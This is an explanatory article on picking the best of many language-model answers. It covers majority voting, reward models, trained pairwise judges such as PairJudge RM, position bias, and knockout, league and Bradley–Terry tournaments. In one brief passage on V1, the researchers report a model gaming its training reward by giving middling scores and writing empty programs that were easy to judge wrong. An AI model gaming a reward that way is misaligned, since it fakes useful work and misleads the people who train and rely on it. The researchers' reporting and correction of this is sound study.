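# Choosing the best of many language-model answers with a trained judge: tournaments, majority voting and the effect of sample count

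## What is the problem of picking one answer from many?

A large language model can answer the same question many times, and its answers often disagree. *Best-of-N* means sampling N answers to one question and returning the one that a selector picks. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on language-model training, Lambert classes it as a sampling technique, meaning that the model itself doesn't change and any gain in accuracy comes from extra computation when it answers.

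Some tasks come with a tool that can select an answer. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and unit tests show whether a program behaves as it should. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these tasks with mathematical word problems, where few automatic tools can tell a right solution from a wrong one. For such problems, the selector may pick the most common final answer or give each solution a score. It may also be a second language model that compares solutions in a tournament.

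### How one question yields many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the routine always took the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the same prompt would give the same text every time, but random draws can give different text. A mathematical solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so one different draw near the start can lead to different working and a different final answer.

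A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary by dividing the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) name two further causes of variation, which are rounding in the machine's arithmetic and the way a system runs many computations at once. They also describe the opposite problem, that answers to an identical prompt tend to be very similar. If all eight answers are near-copies of one wrong solution, a selector has no correct answer to choose.

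The *generator* is the model that produces the answers. A *candidate* is one sampled answer together with its written reasoning, and N is the number of candidates sampled for one question. For a word problem, a candidate consists of some lines of working and a final answer such as "42". Selectors differ in which of these parts they use.

### Single-sample accuracy and coverage

*Single-sample accuracy*, written p or pass@1, is the chance that one candidate is correct. *Coverage*, written pass@N, is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate among the N. For a single question, if the candidates are independent draws, the chance of at least one correct candidate is

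1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each sampled answer independently has probability p = 0.2 of being correct, the chance that at least one of N = 8 answers is correct is about 83%. The pool will therefore usually contain a correct answer even to a question that the generator usually gets wrong.

Coverage over a whole test set is the average of that expression over the questions, and it can't be calculated from the average p alone. Suppose two generators both have an average p of 0.5. The first has p = 0.5 on every question, so its coverage at N = 4 is about 94%. The second always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, so its coverage is 50% for any N. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues call such never-solved cases blind spots in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026).

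Researchers estimate coverage from a large pool of candidates. Brown and colleagues draw many candidates per question, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that a random sample of k candidates from the pool contains at least one correct answer. Suppose 3 of 10 candidates are correct and k is 2. There are 45 ways to pick two candidates and 21 ways to pick two wrong ones, so pass@2 for that question is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

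Coverage is the highest score any selector can reach, because a selector can only return an answer that the generator produced. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the score of an oracle, an imaginary selector that has the answer key. Coverage can overstate a generator's ability when answers are easy to guess. For example, sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right one about 99% of the time.

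A high ceiling also doesn't help if nothing distinguishes correct candidates from wrong ones. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a toy case in which all but one of M possible answers are right, and the generator draws from all M with equal probability whichever one is wrong. Nearly every candidate is then correct, but more samples don't help a selector with no other information identify the wrong answer.

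### Counting the final answers

*Majority voting* returns the most common final answer among the candidates. It is also called self-consistency, a name from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Their method prompts the model to reason in steps, samples several solutions, extracts the final answer from each (for arithmetic, the number after "The answer is") and counts these answers. The reasoning helps produce the answers but isn't used to choose among them. They hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do.

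In majority voting, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) defines it for its experiments, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, which may be far fewer than half. The paper groups equivalent answers before counting, excludes candidates without a readable answer, and breaks ties at random. Voting with one candidate is the same as taking a single sample, and adding a second brings no systematic advantage when both answers are readable, since they either agree or tie.

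In a majority vote, how the wrong answers are spread matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 3 of 8 candidates are correct. If the five wrong ones split into groups of 2, 2 and 1, the correct answer wins with three votes. If all five give the same wrong answer, the correct one loses five to three. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) proves that, in general, merging different wrong answers into one can never help the vote and can hurt it. The paper uses the term "discovery-to-decision gap" for cases where the generator has found a correct answer but the vote does not select it.

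Voting needs answers that can be counted, so Wang and colleagues limit their method to problems whose answer comes from a fixed set. Two answers that end in "42" agree, but two sound pieces of advice may share hardly a sentence. Ahmed and Elafifi write in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) that such free text has "no final token to count". They instead turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, group the vectors that lie close together, and return the most central member of the largest group. Universal self-consistency, an earlier method they compare against, shows the generator all its own answers and asks which is most consistent with the rest. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) tries counting the stretches of text that answers share. All of these methods still measure agreement, so they can choose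 a common mistake as easily as an ordinary vote can.

### Scoring candidates one at a time

A *reward model*, usually built from a language model, takes a question and one candidate answer and outputs a score. Best-of-N with a reward model returns the candidate with the highest score. An outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole, while a process reward model scores each step, and the step scores must then be combined into one. *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses their mean.

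Unlike voting, scoring can take the working into account, and it can rank a lone correct candidate above seven wrong ones. Liu and colleagues object that the scores are often arbitrary and inconsistent. This is partly because the scoring model is usually trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Lambert shows that with this training only the difference between two scores matters, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. Adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged, so this alone doesn't harm best-of-N, but inconsistent scoring of candidates for the same question does.

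A *judge* is a language model used to decide which candidate is correct or better. *Pointwise judging* means evaluating each candidate alone. It includes scoring with a reward model and using a judge that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a solution is correct. Yes-or-no verdicts leave many candidates tied. One remedy is to use the probability the judge assigns to "yes" as a score. Another is weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer.

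### Comparing candidates side by side

In *pairwise judging*, the judge compares two candidate answers. Liu and colleagues, whose system PairJudge RM is the main example of a judge trained for this purpose, illustrate it with a geometry question. A regular hexagon is cut into equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, and the task is to find the hexagon's perimeter. The first candidate finds that each side is 7 inches, multiplies by six and gets 42. The second multiplies the triangle's whole perimeter by six and gets 126. The answers differ at only one step, so the judge can choose between them by deciding whether the hexagon's perimeter is made up of six triangle sides or six whole triangle perimeters.

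PairJudge RM checks both solutions in writing and then labels each one correct or incorrect, so it can pass both or fail both. Other judges only name the better of the two or declare a tie. In either design, the key figure is *judge accuracy*, c, which is the chance that the judge prefers the correct candidate when only one of the two is correct. At c = 0.5, the judge is no better than chance. If both candidates are correct, the right answer survives as long as one of them advances, and if both are wrong, no verdict can produce a right answer.

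*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) says pairwise judging agrees better with human raters because each candidate provides context for the other. But the verdict can depend on the candidates' length, their tone, and which one comes first. The common remedy for this last problem, called position bias, is to run both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. Preferences may also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) adds that a judge may score A above B when it sees them separately but pick B when it sees them together.

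A pairwise judge also lacks information that voting uses, which is how many candidates agree on each answer. If seven of eight candidates end in "42", a judge comparing one "42" with one "126" has no evidence of that majority, so it can overturn a correct one. Choosing among N candidates also requires a procedure to combine the pairwise verdicts, usually a tournament. *Listwise* judging avoids part of this step by showing the judge several candidates together. Toshniwal and colleagues do this with GenSelect, which is limited by how much text the judge can process at once.

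### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most reward models and trained judges start as ordinary language models and then go through further training, which has two main kinds. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on prompts paired with responses it should learn to produce, adjusting its weights so that each token of the given response becomes more probable.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own responses, and a reward model or a fixed rule gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to increase the expected reward. This requires a way to score responses, but no example responses to copy.

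### Three measures of success

Suppose a generator produces 8 candidates for each of ten invented questions. Majority voting and a judge then each choose from the same candidates.

| Question | Correct candidates | Votes for each wrong answer | Majority voting | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | none | right | right |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | right | right |
| 3 | 6 | 1, 1 | right | right |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | right | right |
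| 5 | 4 | 3, 1 | right | wrong |
| 6 | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | right | right |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | wrong | right |
| 8 | 2 | 4, 2 | wrong | right |
| 9 | 1 | 6, 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | 0 | 5, 3 | wrong | wrong |

Of the 80 candidates, 40 are correct, so single-sample accuracy is 50%. Majority voting gets six questions right (60%) and the judge gets seven (70%). Nine questions have at least one correct candidate, so coverage is 90%.

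The *gain over a single sample* is the judge's accuracy minus single-sample accuracy, here 20 percentage points. This figure makes the judge look best, because voting alone provides half of the gain.

The *gain over majority* is the judge's accuracy minus that of majority voting on the same candidates, here 10 points. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, break the gain into rescues, where the judge replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and regressions, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The gain is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions. The judge rescues questions 7 and 8 and regresses on question 5, so the gain is (2 − 1)/10. A judge that rescued only question 7 and kept the majority answer on every other question would have the same gain with no regressions, so it helps to report the two counts separately.

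The third measure is the *share of the distance from majority voting to coverage* that the judge recovers:

(judge − majority) / (coverage − majority) = (70 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 1/3.

Question 10 does not count toward this distance, because no selector could have got it right. Questions 7, 8 and 9 are recoverable, a term *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) uses for questions where the reference answer is wrong but a correct candidate is in the pool. Here the reference answer is the majority's.

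Published recovery figures use different baselines. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure from single-sample accuracy, which for the same judge gives (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 50%. On their scale majority voting recovers 25%, while the measure above starts from majority voting and so gives it zero. Recovery can also be negative if the judge does worse than the vote. A judge that corrected the vote on question 7 but chose wrong answers on questions 4 and 5, which the vote got right, would finish at 50%, ten points below the vote, with a recovery of minus one third. Recovery is also unstable when coverage is barely above majority voting. If only one question separates them, a single verdict can move recovery from zero to 100%.

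## How is a language model trained to compare two answers?

Most capable language models can compare two answers without special training when given the question, both answers and an instruction to pick the better one. A model used this way is a *prompted* judge. A *trained* judge has had further training on comparisons, either by copying written verdicts or by receiving a reward when it chooses correctly. PairJudge RM learned by copying verdicts. Two later systems, Reward Reasoning Models and a small selector trained in 2026, learned from rewards.

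### PairJudge RM: copying verdicts that turned out right

Liu and colleagues started from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. They needed problems whose final answers a program can check and are hard to guess, so they removed proofs, multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions, problems with several parts and problems with garbled text. This left about 426,000 problems. The filtering cut contest problems the most, leaving only 289 of 4,070 from the American AMC and AIME competitions, because most AMC questions are multiple choice.

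Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), wrote 24 candidate answers to each problem. To save money, the researchers skipped problems whose candidates were all correct or all wrong. For the rest, they ran knockout tournaments judged by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The 343,000 tournaments produced 2.2 million comparisons.

The training pairs are taken from tournaments so that they resemble the pairs the student will later judge. In later rounds, for example, both candidates have already passed a check. Random pairs would have been simpler to collect but less representative of this mix.

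The prompt requires the judge to find both final answers, check every step of each solution, and then label each solution correct or incorrect. For each step, the judge must write the evidence before the verdict, because a language model writes from left to right and a verdict that comes first can't depend on the check that follows. The prompt also includes a reminder that two solutions with different final answers can't both be right, though both can be wrong.

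Liu and colleagues then compared Gemini's labels with the known answers and kept only the 1.3 million comparisons, about 59%, in which Gemini had labelled both candidates correctly. They also removed texts that didn't strictly follow the prompt's instructions, which left the 432,000 examples of the dataset PairJudge-432K. Each example consists of the prompt, Gemini's written check and its two labels. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on these examples to turn Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, into PairJudge RM. The training took about 24 hours on a server with eight H100 chips, and Gemini's verdicts cost about $2,000.

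The filter checks Gemini's labels but not its reasoning. Gemini can label both answers correctly through faulty reasoning, which the student then learns to copy. The filter also discards every comparison that Gemini got wrong. Those are probably harder than average, so the student trains on too few of the cases where a good judge would be most useful.

### Reward Reasoning Models: paying for the right choice

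Reinforcement learning can train a judge using only pairs in which the better answer is known, without the teacher that copying needs to write good checks. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train judges, called RRMs, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. An RRM reads a question and two answers, reasons in writing, and then names one answer as better, with no ties allowed. The reward is +1 if it chooses correctly and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of its reasoning.

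The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several verdicts on the same pair, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and six of eight verdicts are right. The average reward is 0.5, so each right verdict scores 0.5 above the average and each wrong one 1.5 below it. If all eight verdicts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

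The training set holds about 420,000 pairs of answers. About 240,000 come from general chatbot requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer in a third of these. The other 180,000 come from questions with checkable answers. Small models answered each question several times, a program marked the results, and the researchers paired a correct answer with a wrong one. The listed training mixture for the 7B judge includes only the general pairs, while the mixture for the 32B judge also includes the checkable ones. Both judges started as Qwen models that had already learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

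To measure what the written reasoning adds, the researchers also trained a judge, DirectJudge, from the same starting models and on the same data, but it gives its verdict without reasoning in writing first. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

| Category | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
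|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Nearly all the benefit was in the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. The 7B judge's error rate there fell by half, and the 32B judge's by about four fifths. In the other categories, the change ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 4.8. This is probably because a judge can find an algebra mistake by redoing the algebra, but writing more doesn't help it decide which of two chat replies has the better tone.

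The accuracy of these judges, c, also varies with the subject. On answer pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), another benchmark, RRM-7B chose correctly 88.0% of the time in mathematics but only 57.9% of the time, close to chance, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. RRM-32B reached 94.3% in mathematics and 67.4% on GPQA.

### Training a small selector on hard lists

A judge learns nothing from a pair that it always gets right, so reinforcement learning works best on difficult examples. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) chose difficult training data for this reason in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to read a numbered list of 2 to 16 candidate answers and output the number of the best one. This is pairwise judging when there are two candidates and the listwise format of GenSelect when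 there are more. They trained the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using a reward that depends on whether the chosen candidate is correct.

The researchers built the mathematics lists under these rules:

- The problem must be one that Qwen3-1.7B itself solves less than half the time. About 37,000 problems met this condition.
- At least one candidate must be correct. Otherwise every choice earns the same reward.
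- At most half the candidates may be correct, so a random choice succeeds no more than half the time.
- The whole prompt may not exceed 16,000 tokens, which keeps training affordable.

The limit on correct candidates also makes a shortcut less reliable. A selector that sees the whole list can count matching answers and pick the most common one, which would usually be right if most candidates were correct. The shortcut can still work under the limit, since three correct candidates out of eight can form the largest group.

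Training a selector takes less grading work because it can only return a candidate from the list, so a program can grade every candidate before training begins. If the model instead merged several candidates into a new answer, the program would have to grade each new answer as it was produced.

Training brought the 1.7B model close to a prompted 8B model in mathematics, but the gains for code were smaller. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests give a less reliable reward, because a faulty program can pass a short list of tests and a correct one can fail over formatting. Comparing programs also requires considering rare inputs and running time, whereas a mathematics problem often has one clear answer.

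Rewards can also go wrong in less obvious ways. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single 4B model both to write programs and to score them two at a time, and they had to prevent two failures. When the reward rose gradually as a score approached the truth, the model learned to give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but wasn't useful. The researchers therefore rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. When pairs could contain two wrong programs, the model could earn the judging reward by writing empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong, so the researchers allowed only pairs with at least one correct program.

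### Does comparing beat scoring alone?

Liu and colleagues tested this by training a pointwise judge, which they call a critic, and a new pairwise judge on the same problems with the same computing budget. Both judges write out a check before giving a label. The researchers tested them on 8,000 candidates from each of two benchmarks, MATH-500 and the harder OlympiadBench. For the pairwise judge, they grouped candidates with different final answers into 4,000 pairs per benchmark. The pairwise judge scored 70.4% on MATH-500 and 64.2% on OlympiadBench, for an average of 67.3%. The critic scored 67.7% and 56.9%, for an average of 62.3%.

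Part of that lead may come from how the researchers formed the pairs. When two answers differ, at most one is right, and the pairwise judge can use this fact to rule out a label, while the critic can't. The judge can use the same fact in a tournament between different answers, so the benefit is real in practice, but it doesn't show that the judge gained from comparing the solutions step by step.

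The lead also shrank when the two judges had to select an answer. With 64 candidates per question on MATH-500, the pairwise judge reached 79.2%. The critic reached 78.6% when a majority vote decided among the candidates left after it removed those it classified as wrong. The difference is three questions out of 500. Using the critic's probability of "correct" as a score did worse, at 76.4%. These probabilities can be erratic. Liu and colleagues show two almost identical correct solutions to the hexagon problem, one of which received 0.0006 and the other 0.9999.

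Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap in *OpenDeepThink*. They prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not train it, to judge 500 pairs of programs for olympiad programming problems. In each pair, one program had passed the hidden tests and the other had failed. The judge was right on 86.2% of pairs when it compared the two programs and on 59.2% when it judged them separately.

These two percentages measure different things. A separate judgment counted as right only if the model accepted the working program and rejected the faulty one. The model accepted 96.4% of working programs but rejected only 62.2% of faulty ones, so in most failures it accepted both. A selector could break such ties at random. Separate judgments would then pick the working program in about 79% of pairs, which reduces the lead from 27 points to about seven.

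Repeating separate verdicts can make up for some of their weakness. On the 64 hardest problems, Zhou and colleagues had 20 initial programs per problem. Choosing among them by 280 separate verdicts, 14 per program, found a working program 26% of the time. Choosing by 40 comparisons was nearly as effective, at 23%, and took a seventh as many calls.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) also focuses on ties. GPT-5, again prompted rather than trained to judge, evaluated 7,000 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. The reference scores used to decide which answer was better measured quality, not correctness. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. Among pairs that tied on GPT-5's scores but had different reference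 scores, direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time.

Singh and colleagues also found that scores clustered near the top of a scale from 1 to 10. On one programming problem, their prompted pointwise judge gave 12 of 16 candidates a 10, although only four were correct. The candidate it selected was too slow to pass. Comparing the candidates with each other led to a faster, correct program.

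If a judge's scores are too coarse to separate two answers, training might fix that. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 answer pairs. The pointwise judge scored each answer separately and was rewarded only when it gave the better answer the higher score. After training, the 8-billion-parameter version gave both answers the same score on just 9.4% of pairs in the PPE benchmark.

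The next table gives, for each of the three studies, the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks the better answer. Each pointwise tie counts as half a success. The pairwise figure for Whitehouse and colleagues is the average over the two orders in which the answers are presented.

| Study | Judge | Training | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | prompted only | 79 | 86 |
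| Landesberg | GPT-5 | prompted only | 61 | 81 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Llama 8B | trained | 59 | 59 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Llama 70B | trained | 72 | 73 |

Comparing answers has a large advantage over scoring them separately for the two prompted judges, and almost none for the trained ones. The tests differ, so the rows don't isolate the effect of training, but they fit the idea that comparison data can teach a judge to give more useful separate scores. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) provides similar evidence. Adding pairs to its 8B judge's training on single answers improved the judge's verdicts on single answers.

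Results from Singh and colleagues' trained judges seem to contradict this. On three programming benchmarks, a model trained with pairwise judging beat one trained with pointwise judging by 6.5 to 7.3 points. But each model also wrote its own candidates, and pairwise training improved those candidates. On CodeContests, the pairwise model was already about 6 points better with a single sample, so better candidates may explain most of its final 7.3-point lead.

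Comparing answers can do worse than scoring them. Landesberg also had GPT-5 choose among four answers, either by scoring each or by comparing all six possible pairs. Scoring recovered 79.8% of the gap between a random choice and the best choice, and comparing recovered 68.6%, though the test had only 40 requests. Scoring also did better with a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, recovering 26.2% against 12.3% for comparing on 100 requests. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports the opposite for small models judging written reasoning, which were close to random when they judged each piece separately but did better when they compared pieces. The case for comparing is therefore strongest when a prompted judge gives many equal scores, and comparing may add little when the scorer is well trained.

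### Position bias and judging in both orders

The order in which two answers appear can change a judge's verdict, an effect called position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues measured it on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult answer pairs. Before any judge training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose correctly in 67.4% of pairs in one order and in 42.3% when every pair was reversed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that the two verdicts did not match in 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

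Judges differ in which answer position they favour. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a general tendency to favour the first answer, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second. When Claude compared text summaries, swapping their order exposed an order effect in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, Claude chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed an order effect in only 142 comparisons, with 68 favouring the second position and 38 the first. A correction that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

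Answer order affects the judge most when the two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Close answers are common in best-of-N, because one generator writes all the candidates and two of them may differ in a single line. Pointwise judging avoids this problem, but a pointwise judge can favour a score because of its place in the list of options, an effect studied in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026).

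Judging each pair in both orders leaves two verdicts to combine. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* counts a win only when both verdicts favour the same answer, and a tie otherwise. Suppose a judge picks the correct candidate 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the possible results are:

- both right: 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%
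- both wrong: 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%
- one right and one wrong: 42%

If a coin toss settles the split verdicts, the correct candidate wins 54% + 21% = 75% of the time. A single verdict with the candidates in random order is also right 75% of the time, the average of 90% and 60%. The two methods are equally accurate whatever the accuracy in each order, so a second call doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss decides every split.

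The second call does show which verdicts are more reliable. In the example, the two orders agree in 58 of every 100 cases, and the judge is right in 54 of those 58, or 93%. A selector can accept these verdicts and examine the other cases further, for instance by asking for more verdicts or by checking which answer has more votes.

Two other methods remove the systematic advantage of position without a second call for each pair. Zhou and colleagues choose the order at random for every comparison. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) begins its tournament by arranging the candidates in a ring. Each candidate is compared with its two neighbours, once in first position and once in second. Liu and colleagues do not report judging pairs in both orders, so the effect of position on PairJudge RM is unknown.

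Training can also reduce position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair into the same training batch, and in one version they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both. For the 8B judge on PPE, this stricter reward cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. The judge's average accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%, so it became more consistent but no better at recognizing the correct answer. The 70B judge, trained on both orders but without the stricter reward, still changed its verdict in 21.9% of pairs.

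## How does a tournament turn comparisons into one choice?

A pairwise judge compares two candidates at a time, but best-of-N may start with 64. A tournament sets which candidates meet and what happens after each match. In the simplest format, a plain knockout, the loser of each match is eliminated. Every match removes one candidate, so picking one from N takes N − 1 matches. The matches within a round can all run at the same time, and each round halves the number of candidates, so 64 candidates need 63 matches in six rounds.

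### The knockout in PairJudge RM

Liu and colleagues changed the plain knockout so that candidates with the same final answer never meet and a match can end without a winner. The procedure is:

1. Group the candidates by final answer, so that all those ending in "42" form one group.
2. Put all N candidates into a pool.
3. Pair each candidate with one from a different group.
4. Have the judge label both candidates in each pair. If it labels only one correct, that one advances. If it labels both correct, pick one at random. If it labels neither correct, drop both.
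5. Return the surviving candidates to the pool and repeat from step 3, until one candidate remains or all the remaining candidates share a final answer.

The grouping saves work, because a match between two candidates that both end in "42" can't change the final answer. It also explains why step 4 uses a coin toss. If the judge passes two different answers, it has wrongly passed at least one of them, and its labels don't show which.

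A judge that can reject both candidates can remove two wrong answers with one call, but it can also remove a correct one by mistake. The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* must always name a winner, so one candidate from each pair advances even when both are wrong.

The published algorithm has no explicit rule for a candidate without a partner, which occurs when the number of candidates is odd or when more than half of them share an answer. Read literally, the algorithm keeps that candidate in the pool for the next round. This gives an advantage to answers shared by many candidates. If seven of eight candidates end in "126" and one ends in "42", only one match per round is possible, and the "42" candidate must win seven in a row, compared with three in a plain knockout. The pairing rule therefore lets the number of candidates that agree affect the result, even though the judge never sees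 that number. This protects a correct majority from a few bad verdicts but also makes a wrong majority harder to overturn.

The algorithm also has no rule for what to return if the last two candidates have different answers and the judge rejects both. An accurate judge will often do this when every candidate is wrong, which does no harm because no choice would have been right. It matters when the judge has wrongly rejected a correct candidate. An implementation therefore needs a fallback, such as a majority vote over the original candidates or a random choice between the last two.

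### A bracket with eight candidates

Suppose a generator produces eight candidates for the hexagon question, whose correct answer is 42. Candidates A1, A2 and A3 end in 42, B1 to B4 end in 126, and C ends in 84. Majority voting returns 126, which has four of the eight votes.

In the knockout below, the judge makes one outright mistake, in the third match, and rejects both candidates in the fourth.

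| Round | Match | Judge's labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (42) – B1 (126) | correct, incorrect | A1 advances |
| 1 | A2 (42) – B2 (126) | correct, incorrect | A2 advances |
| 1 | A3 (42) – B3 (126) | incorrect, correct | B3 advances |
| 1 | B4 (126) – C (84) | incorrect, incorrect | both are out |
| 2 | A1 (42) – B3 (126) | correct, incorrect | A1 advances |

A2 has no opponent in the second round and stays in the pool. After the fifth match, only A1 and A2 remain. Both give the answer 42, so the tournament stops and returns 42. A plain knockout would have taken seven matches.

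The mistake in the third match did no harm because two other correct candidates were still in the tournament. Even if B3 had gone on to beat A1, it would have had to face A2 in a sixth match. But if A3 had been the only correct candidate, that mistake would have eliminated the right answer.

### Giving each candidate several matches

One way to protect a correct candidate from a single bad verdict is to judge each pair in the bracket several times. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) ask the judge for K verdicts on each pair. The candidate that wins more than half of them advances, and a coin toss settles ties. With K = 4, a knockout of 64 candidates takes 4 × 63 = 252 judge calls.

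Another way is to give each candidate several opponents. In a *round robin*, every candidate meets every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 matches, or 2,016 for 64 candidates. The simplest way to pick a winner is to count wins. *Reward Reasoning Model* instead converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under Elo, the expected result of A against B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

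chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Ratings are most useful when every candidate needs a score, and the same researchers used them as rewards for training another model. Counting wins would usually be enough to choose a single answer, since in a round robin every candidate faces all the others.

A full round robin requires many matches, so Chen and colleagues also describe a *league* with sampled opponents. Each candidate plays K opponents drawn at random, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the candidate with the highest average is chosen. Each match counts only towards the average of the candidate whose opponent was drawn, so 64 candidates with K = 4 need 64 × 4 = 256 matches. Zhou and colleagues count each match for both candidates, so giving each candidate four opponents takes only 64 ×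 4/2 = 128 matches.

When candidates face different opponents, a win rate depends partly on the draw. Zhou and colleagues correct for this with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each candidate i a strength s_i and assumes that

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

This is Elo's formula on another scale. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings change match by match, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit considers all the results together and looks for the strengths that best explain them. It maximizes

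Σ ln(chance of the observed result) − (λ/2) Σ s_i²,

where the first sum runs over the matches, the second over the candidates, and λ = 0.01. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The small penalty is necessary because adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Without it, the strength of an unbeaten candidate would also grow without limit.

For example, suppose X and Y have each won two of their four matches, but X's opponents all have strength 1 and Y's all have strength −1. Their win rates are equal. Ignoring the penalty, the Bradley–Terry fit gives X a strength of 1 and Y a strength of −1, because a candidate that wins half its matches is about as strong as its opponents. X would then have an 88% chance of beating Y, even though the two never met.

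Four opponents may be too few when the candidates are close. The system that Zhou and colleagues built keeps about 20 programs and uses the judge's criticisms to rewrite them between rounds of comparison. It compares each program with four others in these rounds and with ten others for the final choice. On the 64 hardest problems, accuracy stayed at 42% after the second rewrite, then rose to 50% with the ten-opponent final comparison. The system also rewrote the programs a third time before that comparison, so the extra matches may not account for all eight points.

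Two formats from sport lie between the knockout and the round robin. In *double elimination*, a candidate is out after two losses. A *Swiss* tournament has about as many rounds as a knockout but eliminates no one. It pairs candidates with similar records and returns the one with the best record.

### Comparing more than two at a time

A match can also have more than two candidates. In GenSelect, Toshniwal and colleagues use matches of up to 16. With 64 candidates, the first round has four matches of 16, and the second has one match among the four winners.

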